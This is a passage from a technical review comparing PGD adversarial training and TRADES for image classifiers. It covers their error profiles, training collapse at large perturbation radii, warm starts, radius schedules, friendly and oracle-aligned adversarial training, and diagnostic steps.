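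There is less sign that the two methods differ in how consistently their models rank across types of perturbation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* measures how well a model's rank under one type of perturbation predicts its rank under another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.82 for PGD-AT and 0.81 for TRADES. The difference was larger on individual datasets, but its direction varied, with TRADES more consistent on aircraft and PGD-AT more consistent on pets.

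### Which images fail

Splitting each method's errors into natural error (wrong even without an attack) and boundary error (wrong only under attack) gives a first idea of how the two methods fail. Both figures can be calculated from the existing results, without extra images.

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, trained at 8/255 | 15.15 | 34.05 |
| PGD-AT, trained at 9.6/255 | 16.40 | 31.79 |
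| TRADES, trained at 8/255 | 17.26 | 30.83 |
| TRADES, trained at 8.8/255 | 17.07 | 30.13 |

At the target radius, TRADES has a natural error about two points higher than PGD-AT and a boundary error three points lower. Training PGD-AT with a larger radius closes more than half of the gap on both measures. Much of the apparent difference between the methods may therefore come from how each one trades natural error against boundary error, which the user can change.

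We can't tell from totals like these whether the methods fail on the same images. If one network classifies 51.8% of attacked images correctly and the other 52.8%, they could be both right or both wrong on as many as 99% of the images or on less than 5%. The transfer test by Arani and colleagues suggests a good deal of overlap, since examples made on one method's network fooled the other on about 36% of images, but some of those images were already misclassified before the attack.

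Anyone who has both networks can count the images on which they disagree. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images, a PGD-AT network withstands the attack on 5,180 and a TRADES network on 5,280 (made-up numbers). If both withstand it on the same 4,700 images, they disagree on 1,060, and the lead of 100 is about three standard deviations. The two networks would be interchangeable for nearly 90% of images. If both withstand it on only 3,000 images, they disagree on 4,460, and the same lead is only 1.5 standard deviations. The average scores would then hide a large difference in behavior, and the choice of method would matter a lot for particular images.

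Per-class accuracy also needs care because CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the sampling error for one class is about 1.6 points, so a network that scores two points lower on cats may not be worse. Neither Gowal and colleagues nor the fine-tuning benchmark compares the losses class by class. Croce and colleagues examined fairness and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) for the models on their leaderboard, but those models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the loss.

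The gradients of the two losses suggest that a TRADES network with β = 6 should be less confident on clean images than a PGD-AT network, because TRADES at high β can pull a correct clean prediction away from its label. A TRADES network with β = 1 might not be less confident. This is only an inference, and a fair measurement would compare networks with similar clean accuracy, since a network that makes more mistakes ought to be less confident.

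All of these comparisons also need a baseline, which is the difference between two PGD-AT networks that differ only in their random seed. These networks will fail on somewhat different images and differ slightly in their per-class results and confidence. Only a clearly larger difference between PGD-AT and TRADES can count as an effect of the loss.

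## Training at large radii

PGD-AT and TRADES usually train without trouble on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. At much larger radii, PGD-AT can fail completely. The loss on the attacked training images stays near its starting value throughout training, and the network becomes a constant classifier, which predicts the same class for every input and so has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with or without an attack.

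### Where training fails

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained networks with PGD-AT at increasing radii. The training loss no longer fell once the radius exceeded about 0.35 on MNIST and about 16/255 on CIFAR-10. This differs from robust overfitting because the network could not fit even the attacked images it trained on.

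They then tried to make training work on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. They changed the random initialization, tried two optimizers with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, varied the batch size from 16 to 10,000, changed the attack's step size and number of steps, and replaced their small convolutional network with ResNet-18. None of these changes helped. Training on single-step FGSM examples appeared to work, but the resulting network had masked gradients. They ran this search only on MNIST, so their threshold for CIFAR-10 comes from one network, ResNet-50, and one training recipe.

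In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) found a similar limit with ResNet-18. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT at radii from 0.03 to 0.15 and attacked them at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose slightly at first, then dropped sharply once the training radius passed 0.06, or about 15/255. On SVHN, the drop came at about half that radius.

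These thresholds depend on the training settings. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST from random weights at a constant radius of 0.4, and it kept 91.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate Shaeiri and colleagues tried. The networks differed too, but the learning rate is a likely reason for the different outcomes. Width also mattered, since networks a quarter as wide or narrower failed to train at the same radius and learning rate.

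*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT at a radius of 16/255. The network reached 64.9% clean accuracy and 26.7% robust accuracy at that radius, so its predictions were far from constant. A run that collapses at 16/255 therefore doesn't prove that the radius is too large for PGD-AT.

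### When a constant classifier minimizes the loss

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained with PGD-AT becomes constant if the radius is large enough. With all its weights at zero, a linear classifier with $K$ classes gives each class a probability of $1/K$, so its loss is $\ln K$ for every image, attacked or not. For any other weights, the worst-case loss rises or stays the same as the radius grows, and beyond some radius no weights give a lower worst-case loss than zero weights.

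If the L∞ radius is at least as large as the largest value in an image, an attacker can replace the image with solid black, which is all zeros. The classifiers in the theorem multiply the inputs by weights and add no bias, so every score is then zero and the loss is $\ln K$. The worst-case loss is therefore at least $\ln K$ for any choice of weights.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues illustrate the effect of a larger radius with an example that has one input $x$ and one weight $\theta$. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$ at $x = 1$, which falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. Without an attack, its slope at $\theta = 0$ is 0.5. Under an attack of radius $\epsilon$, the worst change to $x$ depends on the sign of $\theta$, so the slope is $(1-\epsilon)/2$ just to the left of zero and $(1+\epsilon)/2$ just to the right.

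| Radius | Slope left of zero | Slope right of zero | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | as negative as possible |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | as negative as possible |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | zero |

At radius 0.6, training can still lower the loss by making the weight negative, but the slope is less than half what it was. At radius 1.2, moving the weight away from zero in either direction raises the loss, so gradient descent would leave it at zero.

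The theorem covers only linear models. A similar argument covers every network at an L∞ radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn all images into the same solid gray. Whatever probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ the network gives for gray, its average worst-case loss over ten equally common classes is at least

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\ln p_k \;\ge\; \ln 10.$$

The two sides are equal only when all ten probabilities are 0.1, so a constant classifier is the best possible solution for PGD-AT at a radius of 0.5 or more. But 16/255 is 0.063, an eighth of that radius, so gray images can't explain the failures on CIFAR-10.

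### The loss that a useful network has to beat

The calculations here are derived from the two losses, not from experiments. A network that gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a PGD-AT loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ at every radius. Its TRADES loss is the same, because the clean cross-entropy is 2.303 and the penalty is zero.

Untrained CIFAR-10 networks start with almost the same loss as a network that gives all ten classes equal probability (ln 10, or about 2.3026), and training succeeds only if it lowers the loss from this level. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues measured the average loss of ten networks with random weights and got 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 under an attack of radius 8/255.

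For PGD-AT, a network beats the constant classifier if

$$\text{average of } {-\ln f_\theta(\hat{x})_y} < \ln 10,$$

which means that the geometric mean of the correct class's probability under attack is above 0.1. High robust accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network withstands the attack on 30% of images, giving the correct class a probability of 0.6 on each. If the correct class keeps 5% on the other images, the average loss is 2.25, just below the constant classifier's. If it keeps only 2%, the loss is 2.89. The second network is three times as robust as a constant classifier, yet PGD-AT would prefer the constant one.

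For TRADES, the clean loss plus β times the average KL divergence has to stay below 2.303. With β = 6 and a clean loss of 1.0, the divergence must average less than (2.303 − 1.0)/6 = 0.217. That is about the size of the change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) in the earlier example, which had a divergence of 0.208. The limit for other values is:

| β | Clean loss 0.5 | Clean loss 1.0 | Clean loss 1.5 |
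|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

A network can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident, which favors TRADES, even though these limits might suggest that TRADES with β = 6 would collapse at a smaller radius than PGD-AT.

Suppose two classes are equally common and the radius is so large that the attacker can always swap their predicted probabilities. A constant classifier that gives each class a probability of 1/2 has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

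| Correct class, clean | Correct class, attacked | PGD-AT loss | TRADES loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.734 | 0.673 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 2.390 |

Of the classifiers compared, the constant classifier has the lowest PGD-AT loss. The TRADES loss is lowest for the network that assigns the correct class a probability of 52% on clean images. That network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly.

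The same holds for more classes. Suppose a network's raw scores favor the correct class on average for clean images, and all of them are multiplied by a small number $t$. The clean loss is then below $\ln K$ by an amount roughly proportional to $t$, while the KL penalty grows in proportion to $t^2$. For small enough $t$, this reduction in loss exceeds the penalty at any radius and any finite β. Under PGD-AT, the attack's effect on the loss is also proportional to $t$, so a strong enough attack can cancel the reduction.

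If training found the true minimum of the loss, PGD-AT would produce a constant classifier, while TRADES would produce a network with low-confidence predictions, good clean accuracy and little robustness. Real training may not reach that minimum. A TRADES run can get stuck near its starting point, and with a high β, moving away from that point reduces the loss only slightly.

### How both methods behave at 16/255

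Addepalli and colleagues trained both methods at 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with GAMA, a strong 100-step gradient-based attack, and with the gradient-free Square Attack. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method | Training radius | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.12 | 49.03 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
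| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.66 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.63 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.64 | 10.10 | 18.87 |

Doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 had opposite effects on the two methods' robust accuracy at 16/255. PGD-AT gained 11 points of robust accuracy but lost 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES lost only 5 points of clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell by 9 points, almost to the level of guessing.

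This fits the prediction that TRADES gives up robustness before clean accuracy, but it could also have another cause. The TRADES attack may have been too weak to cover the larger region, or β may have needed a different value at the larger radius. Gradient masking seems less likely, because Square Attack found fewer errors than GAMA, by about the same margin at both training radii. Measuring confidence on clean images would help distinguish these explanations, since the derivation predicts unusually low confidence.

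Training at 16/255 made the network less robust at that radius with TRADES, but not with PGD-AT. Neither method produced a constant classifier. Whether the methods fail at different radii therefore depends on which of these outcomes counts as failure. The table covers only two training radii, with one network per setting, which is too little data to determine where either method collapses.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also trained TRADES over a range of radii, but they compared it with their own variant of TRADES rather than with PGD-AT. A direct test would be to train TRADES and PGD-AT at 12, 16, 20 and 24/255 with the same network and several seeds, tune β and the learning rate at each radius, and record which runs end at 10% clean accuracy.

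### Why optimization gets harder

PGD-AT has produced a useful network at 16/255, so when runs collapse near this radius, the difficulty must be in reaching such a network through training. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues studied this difficulty by measuring gradients during training. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 8/255 and a small network on MNIST at radii up to 0.4.

In the first 2,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10, larger radii gave smaller gradients, so the weights moved less and the training error fell more slowly. Near the end of training, larger radii gave larger gradients, so the weights kept fluctuating instead of settling. In ordinary training, the gradients were close to zero by then. Both effects also occurred on MNIST.

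The early slowdown is similar to the example with one weight, where a radius of 0.6 reduced the slope from 0.5 to 0.2. The late bouncing has a different cause. When the weights change slightly, the worst image within the radius can jump to a completely different place, and the gradient jumps with it. For suitably smooth networks, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove a limit on this change. If two sets of weights are a distance $h$ apart, the gradients of the adversarial loss at those weights differ by at most

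$$a\,h + 2\epsilon\,b,$$

where $a$ measures how fast the gradient changes with the weights and $b$ measures how fast it changes with the image. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second does not. It contains $2\epsilon$ because that is the greatest distance between two images within the radius. This is an upper limit, so the actual jumps may be much smaller.

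The measured curvature of the loss around the trained networks increased with the radius, even after correction for the overall size of the loss, so the solutions were in narrower minima. A small change to the weights in the most sharply curved direction produced very different adversarial examples, while a small change in a random direction hardly altered them.

A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for every training image, the later layers receive the same input each time, so the network's output is constant. The network can't recover because no gradient reaches the earlier layers. Adversarial training favors inactive units because an attack can't change their output. According to Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, entire layers usually become inactive in narrow networks at large radii, which fits the failures of their narrow MNIST networks.

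### Starting from a network trained at a smaller radius

Shaeiri and colleagues propose a warm start as a remedy. They train a network with PGD-AT at a radius where training succeeds, then continue for five epochs at the larger one. For CIFAR-10 they started from a network trained at 8/255 and tested with 200-step PGD. The columns give accuracy in percent at each attack radius.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
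|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

The warm start for training at 16/255 raised robust accuracy at that radius from 18% to 32% and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. On MNIST, going from 0.3 to 0.4 raised robust accuracy at 0.4 from 15% to 90% without lowering clean accuracy. Starting from a normally trained network did not help, so the benefit comes from starting with robust weights, not just from starting with a network that has learned the classes.

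Shaeiri and colleagues examined the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. When training started from random weights, the curve became less regular as the radius grew. With robust starting weights, the curve was roughly bowl-shaped, and every network along the line remained robust at the original radius. Training from robust weights therefore seems to have searched a small region of good networks instead of starting over. This would explain why five epochs were enough, although one line through millions of dimensions is limited evidence.

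The gap between 32% and 18% probably overstates the gain, because the network that scored 18% never trained at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues trained PGD-AT at that radius from the beginning and got 26.7% with a smaller network and a stronger attack, though clean accuracy was only 65%. A warm start may therefore mainly preserve clean accuracy when ordinary training also works.

They also retested the warm start against baselines that they had tuned to about 80% clean accuracy. Under GAMA at 16/255, PGD-AT scored 17.8% with a warm start and 18.2% without one, so the warm start gave no advantage at that level of clean accuracy. GAMA is more reliable here because the AutoAttack figures at 16/255 for the two warm-started networks look swapped.

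The result at 32/255 is of little practical use. Clean accuracy fell to 33%, and robust accuracy was only six points above guessing.

### Raising the radius during training

A schedule raises the radius gradually within one run, so it doesn't need an already trained network to start from. Shaeiri and colleagues increased the radius by 0.01 per epoch on MNIST and reached 91% robust accuracy at 0.4, about the same as with a warm start. They could tell that the radius had become too large when the training loss suddenly rose. On CIFAR-10 they tried linear and exponential schedules with various settings, but the networks either overfitted or had poor robust accuracy.

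Liu, Salzmann and colleagues compared a constant radius with two schedules. In the linear one, the radius in epoch $d$ of $D$ is

$$\epsilon(d) = \min\big(\epsilon_{\text{target}},\ \epsilon_{\max}\, d/D\big).$$

For MNIST they set the target to 0.4 and $\epsilon_{\max}$ to 0.8, so the radius reached the target halfway through the 100 epochs and stayed there. The other schedule follows a cosine curve, starts more slowly and reaches the target after about 61 epochs. The MNIST results at 0.4, in percent accuracy, were:

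| Schedule | Clean | 50-step PGD | APGD-DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 98.4 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| Cosine | 98.9 | 93.4 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| Linear | 98.9 | 93.3 | 86.8 | 83.0 |

The accuracy gains are modest because the constant radius already worked with this network and learning rate. The radius schedules helped more with narrow networks that could not be trained at a constant radius, and they worked over a wider range of learning rates. Gradually raising the learning rate at a constant radius was not enough, because some of those runs still failed to converge.

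Square Attack lowered accuracy by about ten points more than 50-step PGD did. Shaeiri and colleagues tested their MNIST networks with many variants of PGD and with another gradient-free attack, but not with Square Attack. The accuracies of 90% and 91% they reported at radius 0.4 are therefore probably too high.

Training already works at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, so a radius schedule adds little there. The linear schedule raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 under APGD-DLR from 43.4% to 44.6%, and Pang and colleagues found almost no effect from a warm-up of the radius. A schedule is worth trying mainly when training fails.

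### Stopping the training attack early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues offer another explanation for failed training, which they call the cross-over mixture problem. At a large radius, PGD can push an image far past the decision boundary, where it mixes with images of another class. The network then has to assign different labels to images with similar representations in its inner layers, and no boundary separates them well.

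Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), stops the attack on each image soon after the network misclassifies it. Each step works as follows.

1. Run PGD on each image with the usual limit, for example ten steps.
2. When the network first misclassifies an image, take τ more steps on it and stop. If the network never misclassifies it, use all ten steps.
3. Update the weights with cross-entropy on the resulting images, as in PGD-AT.

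The suggested values of τ are 0 to 3, and τ = 10 would give ordinary PGD-AT in this example. The attack becomes stronger by itself during training, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. The attack also needs fewer gradient computations than full PGD.

The ten-class calculation suggests why FAT resists collapse. Exactly at the decision boundary, the correct class ties for the highest probability, which must be at least 0.1. The loss there is therefore at most $\ln 10$, no higher than under a constant classifier. This argument is only approximate, because PGD moves in steps of fixed size and usually overshoots the boundary, and a network can be confidently wrong about an image even before the attack.

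In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FAT kept higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT at every training radius, and the gap widened as the radius grew. With τ = 3, however, FAT's robust accuracy began to fall above a radius of 0.09 (about 23/255), apparently because letting the attack run longer past the decision boundary brings back the problem PGD-AT has at large radii.

The results show FAT's gains from a larger training radius on wide networks tested at the standard radius of 8/255. All figures are percentages. The C&W attack maximizes the margin between class scores.

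| Method | Training radius | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| FAT for TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| FAT for TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |

For the PGD-AT version, doubling the training radius raised accuracy by 3.7 points under PGD and 1.8 points under the margin attack. For the TRADES version, it raised accuracy by 1.1 points under PGD and hardly at all under the margin attack, while clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points. These figures show a trade-off within each version, although Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy.

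Addepalli and colleagues tested FAT on ResNet-18 with stronger attacks. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 slightly lowered its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, from 48.1% to 47.3%. FAT trained at 16/255 was less robust than PGD-AT under GAMA at that radius, scoring 22.9% compared with 26.7%, but its clean accuracy was ten points higher.

### Letting the prediction change when the class does

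FAT avoids images that lie far past the boundary, whereas Addepalli and colleagues change what the network learns from them. In one of their examples, a frog image attacked at 16/255 looks partly like a deer. PGD-AT trains the network to predict "frog" for this image, and TRADES trains it to match its prediction for the clean image. If a person would no longer be sure that the attacked image shows a frog, both training targets are doubtful.

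Oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT) uses human judgment as the oracle. Nobody can label every training example by hand, so the method generates two kinds of image, on the assumption that people would see the original class in only one of them. Its loss, like that of TRADES, combines clean cross-entropy with a KL term.

1. The training radius begins at a quarter of its maximum, stays there for a quarter of the epochs, and then rises steadily until the end of training.
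2. Up to three quarters of the maximum radius, the network trains in nearly the usual way, on attacks that maximize cross-entropy.
3. Beyond that, every other batch uses images that should still look like the original. The attack maximizes cross-entropy minus a penalty for visible change, which it measures with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look to people.
4. The remaining batches use ordinary PGD examples, which may look like another class. Their target is a mixture of the clean prediction and the prediction at an equal or larger radius, so the network may partly change its answer.

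The method also uses adversarial weight perturbation. The table compares ResNet-18 networks with clean accuracy near 80%. The last column gives accuracy under two gradient-free attacks combined.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 79.38 | 48.68 | 17.00 | 25.43 |
| TRADES | 80.53 | 49.42 | 18.23 | 26.20 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.23 | 27.20 |
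| OA-AT | 80.24 | 50.88 | 22.05 | 29.56 |

Addepalli and colleagues trained each baseline at several radii and chose the best settings that kept clean accuracy near 80%. The figures of 17.00% and 18.23% therefore show how well the standard methods do at 16/255 without giving up more clean accuracy, not the results of training at that radius. The TRADES results, for instance, match those of the network trained at 8/255.

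OA-AT is the most robust of the four at both radii, leading TRADES by 3.8 points at 16/255 and 1.5 at 8/255. Its alignment with human judgment mainly preserves clean accuracy and does not produce the gain at 16/255. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the visual penalty and the mixed target, clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2% and accuracy at 8/255 fell by 0.9 points, but accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%.

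The stripped-down version is close to TRADES with weight perturbation and a rising radius. Standard TRADES with weight perturbation, trained at 16/255, reached only 71.6% clean accuracy and 15.9% under GAMA at 16/255, compared with 77.2% and 24.9% for the stripped-down version. The rising radius is a plausible reason for the gap, and if so, a schedule can help a TRADES-like loss on CIFAR-10. But the stripped-down version also attacks cross-entropy instead of KL and perturbs the weights differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

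Addepalli and colleagues treat the gradient-free column as the main test at 16/255 because gradient-based attacks on a robust network tend to make the image resemble another class, while gradient-free attacks usually leave it recognizable. That is a sensible reason, but gradient-free attacks also find fewer errors in general, so part of the difference between the last two columns comes from the weaker search rather than from images that changed class.

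### Failed optimization or an impossible task

Better optimization can't help if the allowed region around an image reaches other classes. Shaeiri and colleagues studied how large a radius can be before even the best classifier does no better than guessing. Finding that classifier is NP-hard in general, but they could calculate its error for some simple distributions.

One is a pair of classes with equal, round normal distributions and an L2 attack. If the centers are a distance $d$ apart and the standard deviation is σ, the lowest possible robust error is

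$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\epsilon - d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that the best classifier's decision boundary is continuous. With centers four standard deviations apart, the error is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at a radius of one standard deviation and 50% at two. The task gets harder gradually, and there is no sudden limit until the radius reaches half the distance between the centers.

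In the other distribution, every input value is exactly 0 or 1, and the attack is L∞. A classifier can recover the original image by rounding each attacked value, so a radius just below 0.5 does no harm. At 0.5 the attacker can set every value to 0.5, and accuracy falls to chance. MNIST is closer to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. This helps explain how networks can score about 90% under PGD at 0.4, even though the regions the attack can reach around the closest pairs of digits overlap at that radius.

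High robust accuracy at 0.4 is still not clearly desirable. A network that rounds pixels ignores faint gray strokes, but people in Tramèr and colleagues' study often saw a new digit after changes within this radius. On CIFAR-10, 16/255 is below the largest radius that the measured class distances permit, and 32/255 is above it. However, Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images can appear to change class at radii that leave high-contrast ones recognizable. Robust classification at 16/255 may therefore be reasonable for most images but impossible for some.

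Training at a large radius can also produce a measured robust accuracy that is too high to be real. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at radius 0.5, starting from weights trained at 0.3, and measured 80% robust accuracy under the training attack. No classifier can reach that accuracy at 0.5, because an attacker can turn every image solid gray. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps reduced the accuracy to 30%, and an attack that used the gradient's actual size instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. Training had made the weaker attack ineffective without making the network robust to stronger ones. The same stronger attacks hardly affected the network trained at 0.4.

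Someone whose training loss stays near 2.303 on a ten-class dataset can use these results to look for the cause.

1. Check clean accuracy. If it is 10%, the network is constant. If it is well above that but robust accuracy is close to zero, the problem is different, and with TRADES the network may have become too hesitant to withstand an attack.

2. Lower the learning rate by a factor of ten and try a wider network. Then try a rising radius or a warm start from a network trained at a radius that works. If any of these brings the training loss well below 2.303 at the full radius, under an attack at least as strong as before, a better solution exists and the original run failed to find it.

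3. Attack the rescued network with more and smaller steps and with Square Attack. If its accuracy collapses, the training attack was too weak for the larger radius. Retrain with a stronger one before comparing methods.

4. If training still fails, ask people to label images that a robust network's attack has altered at the full radius. Frequent changes of label mean that the target itself is too large. If the labels stay the same, the failure is more likely to come from the training, though this can't prove that a better network exists.

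A comparison of PGD-AT and TRADES at a large radius should give both methods the same access to these remedies. If only PGD-AT gets a warm start, or only TRADES gets a rising radius, any difference in results may come from that help in leaving the starting plateau rather than from the loss.
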